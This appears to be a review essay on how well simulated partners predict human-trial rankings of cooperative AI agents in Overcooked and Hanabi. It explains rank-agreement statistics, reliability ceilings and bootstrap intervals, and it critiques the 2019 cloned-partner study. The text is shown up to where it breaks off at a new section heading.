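# Do simulated partners rank cooperative AI agents the way human trials do?

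## Simulated partners, human trials and the question of ranking

Human-AI coordination research studies AI agents that share a task with a person. It mostly uses cooperative games, where both players receive the same score and an agent does well only if its play fits its partner's. The agents usually learn through reinforcement learning, in which they play many games and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Their partners during training are nearly always other programs. Researchers then test how well an agent plays with a partner it has never played with before, an ability called zero-shot coordination. They can run this test with people or with simulated partners, which are programs that take the person's place.

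Testing agents with simulated partners is much faster than testing them with people. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, timed several versions of the cooking game Overcooked. The original ran at about 3,400 steps a second, and their own version, playing 1,024 games at once on one graphics card, reached 5.6 million. A standard game lasts 400 steps, so the original can run about eight games a second and the new version about 14,000, not counting the time the agents need to choose their moves.

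Trials with people take longer than tests with simulated partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in a session with a median length of 34 minutes and a fee of $11. This produced 73 games per agent, spread over two kitchens. Hanabi, a card game, takes even longer. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) needed one and a half to two and a half hours per person to get six games from each of 29 people. With ethics approval and recruitment, a modest trial takes weeks. By contrast, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers every entrant 1,000 test games with programs that imitate human Hanabi players.

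Researchers therefore run simulations first, and the results often decide which agents they test with people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used unfamiliar programs as a "cheap proxy" for people and let the results guide which agents they brought to their human trial. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, ran 125 games for every pairing in a large pool of Hanabi agents on a single machine, but had time to test only eight of those agents with people. An agent that does badly in simulation may never be tested with people, in which case any error in its simulated result goes undetected. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, write that how well such rankings predict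 coordination with people "is rarely tested directly".

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the direct tests use one of two games. One is based on the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) turned into a research environment in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen, all of which both can see. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever it faces. The pair must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while the soup cooks, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the team tries to make as many as it can in 400 steps.

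The difficulty depends on the floor plan, and five layouts recur across the literature. Cramped Room is one small shared space where the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver, so the pair gains by dividing the work. In Coordination Ring, both cooks move around a loop and block each other unless they settle on a direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, it is more efficient to pass onions across a central counter than to carry them around it, but newcomers may not notice this.

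Later studies used different recipes. Strouse and colleagues used tomatoes and counted deliveries instead of points, so a score of 10 in their study corresponds to 200 in Carroll's. Their games were also longer, at 540 steps. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added layouts with both onions and tomatoes and with several orders, and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) used Multi-strategy Counter, where the cooks can make two dishes from different ingredients. Adding recipes gives two sensible players more ways to want different things.

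*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious objection to Overcooked as a test. It traces most failures between separately trained agents on the original layouts to unfamiliar situations, and fewer to clashing strategies. A person who leaves plates on several counters can make a trained agent stop, even though the agent has every skill it needs to make the next soup.

Hanabi puts the difficulty in communication. In the two-player game each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's hand, never their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and in each colour there are three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On a turn a player does one of three things:

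- plays a card, which joins its stack if it is the next in order and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives;
- discards a card, which recovers a hint token;
- gives a hint, which uses up one of eight tokens and points out every card in the partner's hand of one chosen colour or one chosen rank.

The score is the number of cards on the stacks, so 25 is perfect. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that much of the earlier research instead counted the cards played up to that moment. Averages from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

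Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal meaning. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a partner who points out a green card. The card's colour is grounded information, meaning it is true whoever gave the hint. If the two players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this" by convention. A partner with a different convention will misread the hint and may lose the team a life.

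### Kinds of simulated partner

The simplest simulated partner is a copy of the tested agent. It needs no separate development, since the same policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation) controls both players. The resulting self-play score can greatly overstate how well the agent cooperates with other partners, because a copy shares every private convention the agent learned in training.

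Researchers can also pair an agent with a pool of other agents, which they either train separately or collect from earlier projects. The agent's average score with these partners is its cross-play score. On Counter Circuit, ten agents that Gessler and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with one another. Cross-play scores depend a good deal on which agents are in the pool. Some authors reserve "zero-shot coordination" for partners that come from the same training method and use "ad hoc teamplay" for partners from any source. The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues reports the two kinds of cross-play separately.

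A human proxy is a partner trained on records of human behaviour. The usual technique is behaviour cloning, which treats play as a classification problem of predicting the action a person took in a given situation. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 recorded games between people for each layout, divided them in two, and trained a clone on each half. They made one clone available for training agents and kept the other for testing, so that ordinary agents would not be tested with a partner they had trained with. The clones sometimes got stuck repeating a useless move, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in one place. Dizdarević and colleagues had far more data, over 100,000 two-player games. After cloning, they improved the proxy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from the cloned behaviour. The proxy score is the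 team score an agent achieves with a human proxy, however that proxy was trained.

Researchers can also design a partner instead of learning it from records, either by programming explicit rules or by starting with an account of how people decide and setting its parameters. The simulated human in *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) has some parameters fitted to human data and others chosen by hand. Simmons and colleagues took their partner's parameters from physiology. In their spacecraft-landing task, the tested agent controls the main engine and the partner controls the side thrusters. The partner learns to fly under human-like limits, with an average lag of 140 to 190 milliseconds between seeing and acting and no ability to notice small changes in speed or tilt.

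The newest option is a language model, which needs no training on the game. The researcher describes the situation in words and asks for a move. Justus and Baber (2025) did this in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* with a hunting game in which a stag is worth more than a hare but takes two hunters to catch. Their prompt listed the payoffs and four distances and required a one-word answer. Adding the sentence "You are risk averse" made the model play more cautiously.

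None of these partners is both low in cost and close to a person. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rated self-play agents low in cost but too similar to agents' training partners. It rated human proxies medium in cost and lacking in variety, and purpose-written rule-based partners varied but high in cost. It gave real people the same high cost rating as the rule-based partners and marked only people as not reproducible.

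### The agents under test

A handful of training methods appear again and again as the things being ranked.

A self-play agent trains only with itself. It is the standard baseline, and usually a strong one by its own self-play score.

A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner. Carroll and colleagues approximated the best response to a cloned human by training an agent in the kitchen with the clone, which they treated as part of the environment. Strouse and colleagues call this method behavioural cloning play.

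Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a training method that uses no human data. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end of training. Then they trained a new agent with these frozen versions as its partners. The partners differ in habits because they come from separate runs, and in skill because they were saved at different stages, so the new agent has to adjust to both.

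Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced Other-Play in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and illustrated it with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Each self-play run settles on a 1-point lever, but different runs settle on different ones, and strangers who each pick among the nine at random score about 0.11 on average. Other-Play randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game during training, so an agent cannot rely on "the third lever" and learns to pull the 0.9-point lever, the only one that stands out. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable in the same way.

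Off-Belief Learning goes further in avoiding conventions. The agent learns to interpret every past move as if a fixed base policy had made it, while planning its future moves properly. If the base policy is random, the agent learns from a hint about a green card only that the card is green. This level 1 agent then serves as the base policy for level 2, which can therefore infer a little about why a partner acted. Further levels repeat the step.

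Rule-based bots do not learn; a programmer writes their strategy. The most relevant one here is SmartBot, a Hanabi program built around common human conventions. Any of these agents can also serve as a simulated partner for another, so a program's role may change from one experiment to the next.

### Size, order and liking

The scores that several agents get with a simulated partner might predict three things about people, which studies often fail to separate. The first is each agent's human-team score, meaning the points it gets with real people. The second is the order of the agents by that score. The third is their order by human rating, which is what people say about an agent after working with it. A rating may come from agreement with statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way", which *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* put to its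 players, or from a direct choice between two partners.

Three imaginary agents are enough to pull these apart. The numbers are invented, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Agent | Score with simulated partner | Human-team score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 3.1 |
| B | 160 | 100 | 5.4 |
| C | 120 | 80 | 4.6 |

The simulation predicts the size of scores poorly, overstating agent A's by 80 points and even agent C's by 40. Yet it orders the agents by score exactly right, so the rank correlation, which measures agreement between two orderings on a scale from -1 to 1, would be 1. By rating, the order is B, C, A, so the agent that came first in simulation is the one people like least. The selection regret, which is what a developer loses by picking A based on the simulation, is zero in score and 2.3 points in rating.

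Simulation can also predict each agent's score accurately and still get the ranking wrong. If three agents score 101, 100 and 99 in simulation and 99, 100 and 101 with people, every prediction is within two points but the ranking is reversed. Differences that small would seldom matter in practice, but agents in published comparisons can have similar scores, and a trial with a few dozen games per agent may be too small to distinguish them.

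A simulation's use determines what it must predict correctly. Choosing the better of two training methods only requires ranking them correctly by score, so a simulated partner that inflates every score equally does no harm. Deciding whether a human-AI team is good enough to deploy requires accurate scores. If people are free to stop using the agent, their ratings of it may matter more than the team's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make only tomato soup, although tomato soup takes extra moves. An agent trained only to maximize points interferes with that plan. The score doesn't measure the cook's preference, and testing with a simulated partner that had no soup preference would not have revealed the problem.

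## How to measure whether two rankings agree

There are several ways to measure how well a simulated ranking agrees with a human one, and they can give very different answers on the same data, as the five imaginary agents below show. Suppose each human-team score is an average over 30 games.

| Agent | Score with simulated partner | Human-team score | Rank in simulation | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
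| P | 200 | 112 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 190 | 118 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 170 | 124 | 3 | 1 |
| S | 160 | 110 | 4 | 4 |
| T | 60 | 36 | 5 | 5 |

### Five measures

Spearman's coefficient uses only the ranks. For each agent, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. With n agents and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

P and R are each two places out and the others are in the right place, so the squared differences add up to 8. The denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/120 = 0.6. Random orders would give an average ρ of 0.

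Kendall's tau looks at pairs of agents. A pair is concordant if the same agent is ahead in both rankings, and discordant if not.

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Five agents make ten pairs. Three are discordant (P–Q, P–R and Q–R), so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, or 70% here. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ranked nine AI agents by the reactions of simulated users and compared each simulator's ranking with one based on real users' reactions. One simulator reached a tau of 0.67 and another 0.44. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so without ties those values mean 30 and 26 pairs in the right order.

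Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. If x is an agent's simulated score, y its human-team score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages across agents,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

This comes to 7,660/8,100, or 0.95. Pearson's r is high when the points lie close to any rising straight line, so doubling every simulated score doesn't change r.

The two remaining measures concern only the choice of a winner. The first is whether the rankings agree on first place. Here they don't, because P leads in simulation but R leads with people. The second is selection regret, which is 124 − 112 = 12 points for picking P instead of R.

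So the same table gives 0.95, 0.6, 0.4, a wrong winner and a loss of 12 points. A ranking with a lower correlation can also have less regret. A simulated order of R, T, S, P, Q has a Spearman value of 0 but no regret, because R ranks first, while Q, R, P, S, T has a Spearman value of 0.9 and a regret of 6 points.

The natural baseline for regret is a random pick, which would lose 24 points on average in this table. Measured regret is also biased upward, because the agent that did best with people was probably somewhat lucky. If scores in single games have a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 30 games has a standard error of 7.3 points. Five equally good agents would then show an average regret of about 8.5 points, although the true loss is zero. One remedy is to use half the participants to identify the best agent and the other half to measure the regret.

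### How little five agents can prove

Five agents can be ranked in 120 different orders. One matches the human order exactly, four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours and have a Spearman value of 0.9, and the rest have lower values. A simulator that ranked the agents at random would therefore reach 0.9 or more in 5 cases out of 120, or about 4% of the time. It would reach at least 0.6, the value in the invented table, in 21 cases out of 120, or 17.5% of the time.

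A value of 0.9 therefore just passes the usual 5% test, and anything lower fails. This threshold applies to a single comparison. If a study compares rankings separately on five Overcooked layouts, and the results are independent, a simulator that ranks agents at random has a 19% chance of reaching 0.9 on at least one of them. With eight agents, about 0.64 is enough to pass the 5% test.

Machine translation developers face the same problem because they rely on automatic quality scores in place of human judges. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) compared such scores with human ratings of systems from a 2019 competition. For German to English, the widely used BLEU score had a Pearson correlation of 1 with the human ratings for the systems that people ranked second to fifth, but −1 for those ranked first to fourth, even though the two groups had three systems in common.

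### The weak agent

Agent T is far worse than the rest, and any reasonable simulator would notice. Taking it out changes most of the results.

| Measure | All five agents | Without T |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.95 | −0.06 |
| Spearman | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Kendall | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Selection regret | 12 | 12 |
| Average regret of a random pick | 24 | 8 |

Nearly all of the Pearson correlation came from T. Among the four agents that a developer might seriously consider, the simulated scores carry no useful information, and a random pick would lose less on average than P does.

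Rank correlations reduce the effect but don't remove it. If T is certain to come last in both rankings and the simulator orders the other four agents at random, Spearman's coefficient averages 0.5 instead of 0. The chance of reaching 0.9 rises from 4% to 17%, since 4 of the 24 possible orders of those agents reach it. This matters in practice because studies usually include a self-play baseline. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of five Overcooked agents, self-play came last with people and with every kind of simulated partner.

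Mathur and colleagues found that a few outliers can greatly change a correlation in real data. For English to German, one automatic score had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 systems, but −0.01 once they removed two outliers. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. An outlier can also lower a correlation. For English to Russian, removing one poor system that the automatic score had rated highly changed the correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) reports that adding the uncorrected text as one more "system" raised most correlations so much that the measures became hard to compare.

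To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues take each system's distance from the median human score and divide it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They discard any system with a result above 2.5. T comes out at 8.5 and R, the next furthest, at 1.3. They deliberately use only the human scores, because a system that people and the automatic score rate very differently may be the most informative one in the set.

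### Near-ties

With human partners, P averaged 112 points and S averaged 110. If S had averaged 113, the two would have swapped places and Spearman's coefficient would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.3. A 3-point change could easily be chance, because each average has a standard error of 7.3. The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 10, so even if P really is 2 points better, S would come out ahead in 42% of repeat trials.

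By the same calculation, only the four gaps that involve T are larger than two standard errors. The trial therefore shows that T is the worst agent but not how the other four rank, so a low rank correlation is weak evidence against the simulator.

The organisers of the translation competitions first used Spearman's coefficient. They switched to Pearson's in 2014 because many systems had almost equal scores, and swaps among them lowered the rank correlation. But Pearson's has its own problem, as the case of T shows. A third option is to count only pairs whose human scores differ by more than chance would explain. Zhou and colleagues instead average tau with a measure of how closely the gaps between agents match, so that a gap of 1 point no longer counts the same as a gap of 50.

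An automatic measure can be right when the human sample is wrong. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) describes human averages as unbiased but noisy, and automatic scores as biased but steady. When judgments are few or two systems are close, the automatic score can pick the better system more often. In one competition the paper cites, the first human evaluation contradicted most automatic scores on one pair of systems, and a second human evaluation agreed with the scores. Even with over a thousand judgments per system in the paper's translation data, a predictor that always picked the truly better system would have disagreed with the human ranking on about 5% of pairs. Trials of cooperative agents, with a few dozen games per agent, are much noisier.

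### Individual ratings and agent averages

Some studies correlate agents' averages and others correlate individual games or ratings. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give formulas for both, in their case for computer-written summaries of many documents. With agents in place of summarization systems and participants in place of documents, they become:

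- agent level: average each agent's results over all participants, then correlate the averages across agents;
- participant level: correlate across agents separately for each participant, then average the correlations.

The agent-level figure measures how well a simulator predicts the overall order of the agents, and the participant-level figure measures how well it predicts one person's order. The participant-level figure is usually lower because one person's results are noisy and tastes differ. In one of Deutsch and colleagues' data sets, a common automatic score correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 for summarization systems and 0.3 for single summaries.

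Some authors instead compute a single correlation across all individual ratings. Suppose five agents have true average ratings of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, and a simulator predicts these averages perfectly. If individual ratings scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation between the predictions and the individual ratings is only about 0.43. A reader could conclude that the simulator is mediocre even though it ranks the agents perfectly.

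Pooling can also make two measures seem to agree more than they do. For example, three people might each play one game with agent X and one with agent Y. With X, they score 80, 100 and 120 points and give ratings of 4, 5 and 6. With Y, they score 90, 110 and 130 and give ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Across the six games, score and rating have a correlation of 0.66, because more skilled players score higher and give higher ratings with either agent. Yet Y has the higher average score and X the higher average rating, so choosing an agent by score would mean choosing the one that players rated lower.

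### The reliability ceiling

A correlation of 0.6 between simulated and human rankings might be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how consistent the human data are. If two groups of people from the same trial produce quite different rankings, no simulator can match both. Researchers usually check consistency by splitting the participants at random into two halves, averaging each agent's results within each half, and correlating the two sets of averages. They repeat this with many random splits, often 1,000, and average the correlations.

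In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) applied this check to 22 new questions in a survey of the Baltimore area. A language model had answered the questions in advance in the role of earlier respondents, and the researchers compared its ranking of the questions with that of 1,161 real respondents. All agreement figures are Spearman values.

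| What the questions were ranked by | One half of the people with the other half | Simulation with all the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between employed and unemployed | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.08 |

For employment, the simulation seems to have reached the limit and even passed it. But the half-with-half figure is not the highest possible correlation, for two reasons. Each half contains only half the people, so it is noisier than the full sample. And both halves contain noise, whereas a perfect simulator would contain none. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the standard correction. If h is the correlation between halves, the reliability of the full sample is 2h/(1 + h), known as the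 Spearman-Brown formula, and the ceiling is its square root:

ceiling = √(2h / (1 + h)).

For employment, 0.55 becomes a reliability of 0.71 and a ceiling of 0.84, so a simulation at 0.57 has considerable room to improve. For political views, the ceiling is about 0.72, so 0.08 is a real failure, not just the result of noisy data. These ceilings are approximate because the formula comes from Pearson's correlation and Bafna and colleagues used Spearman's. Maier and colleagues show that common methods can set the ceiling too low, so a simulator scoring slightly above it isn't suspicious.

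Reliability is also the share of the variance between agents' averages that reflects real differences. In the invented table, a standard error of 7.3 points corresponds to a noise variance of 53. The five human-team scores have a variance of 1,310, so their reliability is about 0.96 and the ceiling is 0.98. Without T, the variance is 40, which is less than noise alone would typically produce. The high ceiling for all five agents is therefore misleading, because the trial can't separate the four agents that matter.

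Noise on either side lowers the correlation that researchers observe. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of simulated scores × reliability of human scores).

If the two rankings have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 will show up as about 0.6. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives an estimate of the true one, but with few agents and unreliable data the estimate can exceed 1, the maximum possible correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.6 with a perfectly reliable simulator and a human reliability of 0.3 gives an estimate of 1.1. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, treats effects with a split-half reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable, and does not take a small correlation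 in such cases as evidence that no relationship exists.

Thousands of simulated games remove most of the noise from the simulated averages, but a human proxy retrained from a different random start may still rank the agents differently. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measures this kind of reliability by training ten versions of a model and averaging the correlations between all 45 pairs. The same procedure would work for proxies.

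### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates how much a result might vary by drawing new samples from the data already collected. Deutsch and colleagues draw on both sides of the table at once. For a trial in which every participant played with every agent, the procedure is:

1. Draw participants at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the trial. Some people will appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep each person's games together.
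2. Draw agents in the same way, keeping each agent's simulated and human results together.
3. Recalculate the averages and the rankings, then the chosen measure of agreement.
4. Repeat several thousand times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the values. The rest span a 95% interval.

Resampling only participants gives an interval that applies to new people with these particular agents. Resampling agents too extends it to new agents of a similar kind, which a developer needs before trusting a simulator with the next design. Deutsch and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by calculating intervals on half of their systems and documents and checking them against the other half. In one data set, nominal 95% intervals from resampling only documents contained the other half's correlation 68% of the time, compared with 80% for resampling only systems and 94% for resampling both.

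Properly calculated confidence intervals for rank agreement are wide. With 16 summarization systems and 100 documents, the interval for Kendall's tau between a standard automatic score and human ratings ran from −0.09 to 0.84. The automatic score might therefore order anywhere from fewer than a tenth to just over half of the system pairs differently from the human ratings.

Step 2 is very crude with only five agents. An average draw contains only 3.4 different agents, and the repeats create ties, so the step needs a version of tau that handles them. About a third of the draws leave out T, and in those the correlation mostly disappears. An interval based on participants alone will be much narrower, but it applies only to the five agents in the trial.

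Comparing two simulators requires an interval for the difference between their correlations, calculated from the same draws, because both are compared with the same noisy human data. Separate intervals for the two correlations can overlap even when the correlations differ consistently. Zhou and colleagues used paired draws to test whether tau would detect bias in a simulator. When they told the simulated users to favour one agent, tau fell by only 0.04, but the interval for the fall ran from 0.02 to 0.08, which excludes zero.

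## The 2019 Overcooked study with a cloned partner and 60 players

Many later Overcooked studies follow the design that Carroll and colleagues used in 2019. They trained agents in several ways, scored them with a clone of human play that the agents had not trained with, and then tested agents from some of the same training methods with people. They argued that self-play's recent success against human experts in Go, Dota and StarCraft would not carry over to cooperation, because the other player's mistakes can only help an agent in a two-player competitive game but can hurt it in a cooperative one.

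Two small game trees in the paper show how the other player's mistake can help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In the competitive tree, the agent picks the branch that earns it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, it picks the branch that is worth 8 points if its partner gives the best reply, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1 point, the worst result in the tree. An agent that has only played with itself has had no practice with such mistakes.

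### Two clones from one set of games

The human records came from pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who played each game for about 1,200 steps. Carroll and colleagues removed incomplete games and those that scored roughly less than one person could have scored alone. The cut-off was 220 points in Cramped Room. This left 12 games for Forced Coordination and 15 to 17 for each of the other layouts, so the clones never learned from the weakest or least cooperative pairs.

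The researchers divided these games at random into two halves and trained five clones on each half. Each clone was a small neural network that took in 64 hand-picked facts about the kitchen, such as where the nearest onion was. It chose each move from the current situation, with no memory of what its partner had done earlier.

Carroll and colleagues then picked one clone by hand from each set of five. They wanted the proxy, which would test the agents, to score slightly higher than the clone that agents could train with. They reasoned that a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it imitates, so an agent that moves from a clone to a real person should meet a somewhat better player. Every agent on a given layout faced the same proxy, and the agents might have ranked differently with another of the five.

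Most of the clones scored about as well as an average person when paired with their own copies on Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. *BCR-DRL* (2024), which uses the clones on the three better layouts, states that their creators had already validated their reliability. That claim is too strong, since a clone can match the average human score while playing quite differently. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared the clones' games with the original human ones on three layouts and found that people divided the cooking and delivering in more ways than the clones did.

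In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* again trained its test clones on a held-out part of the 2019 games, this time 30%. For Forced Coordination, that is three games.

### Scores with the proxy

Carroll and colleagues compared four kinds of learned agent on all five layouts. The first was trained by ordinary self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three agents train with one another and an altered copy of the best regularly replaces the worst. The third, the clone-trained agent, approximated a best response to the training clone. On every layout except Forced Coordination, it trained first in self-play and then gradually switched to training with the clone, because agents that began with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work. The fourth, the imitation agent, was the training clone itself, put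 in the agent's place.

Each agent played 100 games of 400 steps with the proxy, and the researchers repeated this for five training runs. They published the scores as bar charts without listing the values. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with themselves but far lower with the proxy. The clone-trained agent did much better with the proxy than either of them, and the imitation agent usually scored in between.

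A weak partner lowers any agent's score, so the drop might only have come from the proxy's mediocre play. To check this, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself. It scored less than self-play agents did with their own copies, and the gap is roughly how much the proxy's mistakes lowered the score. But it scored far more than self-play agents did with the same proxy, so much of their drop came from poor coordination.

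On two layouts, the researchers also tested agents that plan by searching through possible moves. A planner that assumed an ideal partner did very well with a copy of itself but badly with the proxy, partly because the proxy moved more slowly than the plan required. A planner that knew exactly how the proxy would act did much better. But a planner that used the training clone to predict the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing, even though both clones came from the same pool of human games. These tests were an extreme case, because both players always took their most likely action, so no random move could break a loop. Even so, they show that a proxy score can depend heavily on which clone is used as the test partner.

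### The trial with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk to play with the self-play agent, the population-trained agent or the clone-trained agent. Each person played all five layouts in a fixed order with only one agent, so the trial compared team scores but could not compare people's preferences between agents. The agents moved at full speed. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* later added seven idle steps before each of its agents' moves, because people in its earlier trials had disliked much faster partners that left them little to contribute.

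The clone-trained agent had the highest average score on three layouts and about matched the better of the other two agents on the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, gave F(2,224) = 6.49 (p ≈ 0.002). In direct comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). On some layouts, people scored higher with the clone-trained agent than with another person.

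So the proxy picked the right winner, and a developer who trusted it would have lost few or no points on any layout. But with three agents, ranking at random would pick the right winner a third of the time and get the whole order right a sixth of the time. The whole order is also hard to check, because the paper reports no significant difference between the two losing agents. The imitation agent, which usually came second with the proxy, never played with people. Carroll and colleagues argue that it would have lost to the clone-trained agent, since an imitator seldom outscores the people it copies. Their argument is plausible for the layouts where the clone-trained agent beat pairs of people, but it doesn't show whether the imitation agent would have beaten the self-play agent.

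The statistical result also depends on which games are included. After looking through the records, the researchers removed 41 of about 300 games. In some, the person had done nothing or the record was too short. In many others, people had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With those games restored, F falls to 4.10 with 250 degrees of freedom. The paper reports p < 0.01 for this result, but the correct value is about 0.018. The clone-trained agent still beats the population-trained one, but its lead over self-play is not quite significant (p = 0.06). Leaving out uncooperative players is reasonable if the question is how well agents coordinate with people who are trying to cooperate, though a deployed agent would also meet people who aren't.

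Another weakness is that the p-values probably understate the uncertainty. The test had 224 degrees of freedom, which means it counted games rather than people, although each person could contribute five games with the same agent and a skilled player would raise all five scores. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues also noticed that the error bars were clearly apart in only two layouts.

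After the human trial, Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings and reran the simulations, but they didn't rerun the trial. The agents in the published simulation results therefore differ slightly from the ones people played with. The study compares how three training methods rank with simulated and human partners, which is a looser test than pairing the same three agents with both kinds of partner.

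### Why the gap was smaller with people

The clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them, while the proxy keeps playing the same way. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried a finished soup right and then down, even when their partner blocked the way and the other route was free. People learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, these agents usually stuck to one direction of travel for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until the person gave way. The proxy could get out of these collisions only through its random moves.

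This kind of adaptation should help the self-play agents most, since they have the most habits to work around. The clone-trained agent already adjusted to its partner in several situations. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used both pots, while the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting as its human partner filled the bottom one. If people make up for the worst agents' faults, simulation will exaggerate the differences between agents even when it ranks them correctly. The ranking could also change if some agents' faults are easier to learn than others'.

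Carroll and colleagues present this explanation as a guess, and later evidence for it is mixed. McDonald and Gonzalez had 23 people play 20 games each with one self-play agent in their version of Cramped Room. Over time, people delivered a larger share of the soups themselves, but team scores didn't rise significantly, while pairs of people improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent could do so much of the work alone that people's learning hardly affected the score. They compared whole games, so they could have missed people who worked out the agent's habits in the first minute.

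The proxy may also have widened the gap in simulation. The clone-trained agent had practised with a network of the same design as the proxy, trained on games from the same pool of players and fitted with the same rule for getting unstuck. Any quirk the two clones shared would have helped the agent with the proxy but not with people, so its lead would shrink in human trials even if people learned nothing during play. Carroll and colleagues accept that the training clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) does not use proxy scores for clone-trained agents, because they can exploit the measure too easily. The 2019 results can't separate the effect of shared quirks from that of people adapting to their partners. Comparing scores from the early and late parts of each game might, since only adaptation would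 let the self-play agents catch up as the game goes on.

The clones also varied in quality. Carroll and colleagues call the training clone "a very poor human model" on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and they think this is why the clone-trained agent did less well with people on those layouts. The proxies for the two layouts were trained the same way, on about as little data. A high score with these proxies could mean that an agent had learned to work with bad clones, so the simulated ranking deserves less trust on these layouts, where good play depends most on a shared plan.

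### Human-like partners or just varied ones

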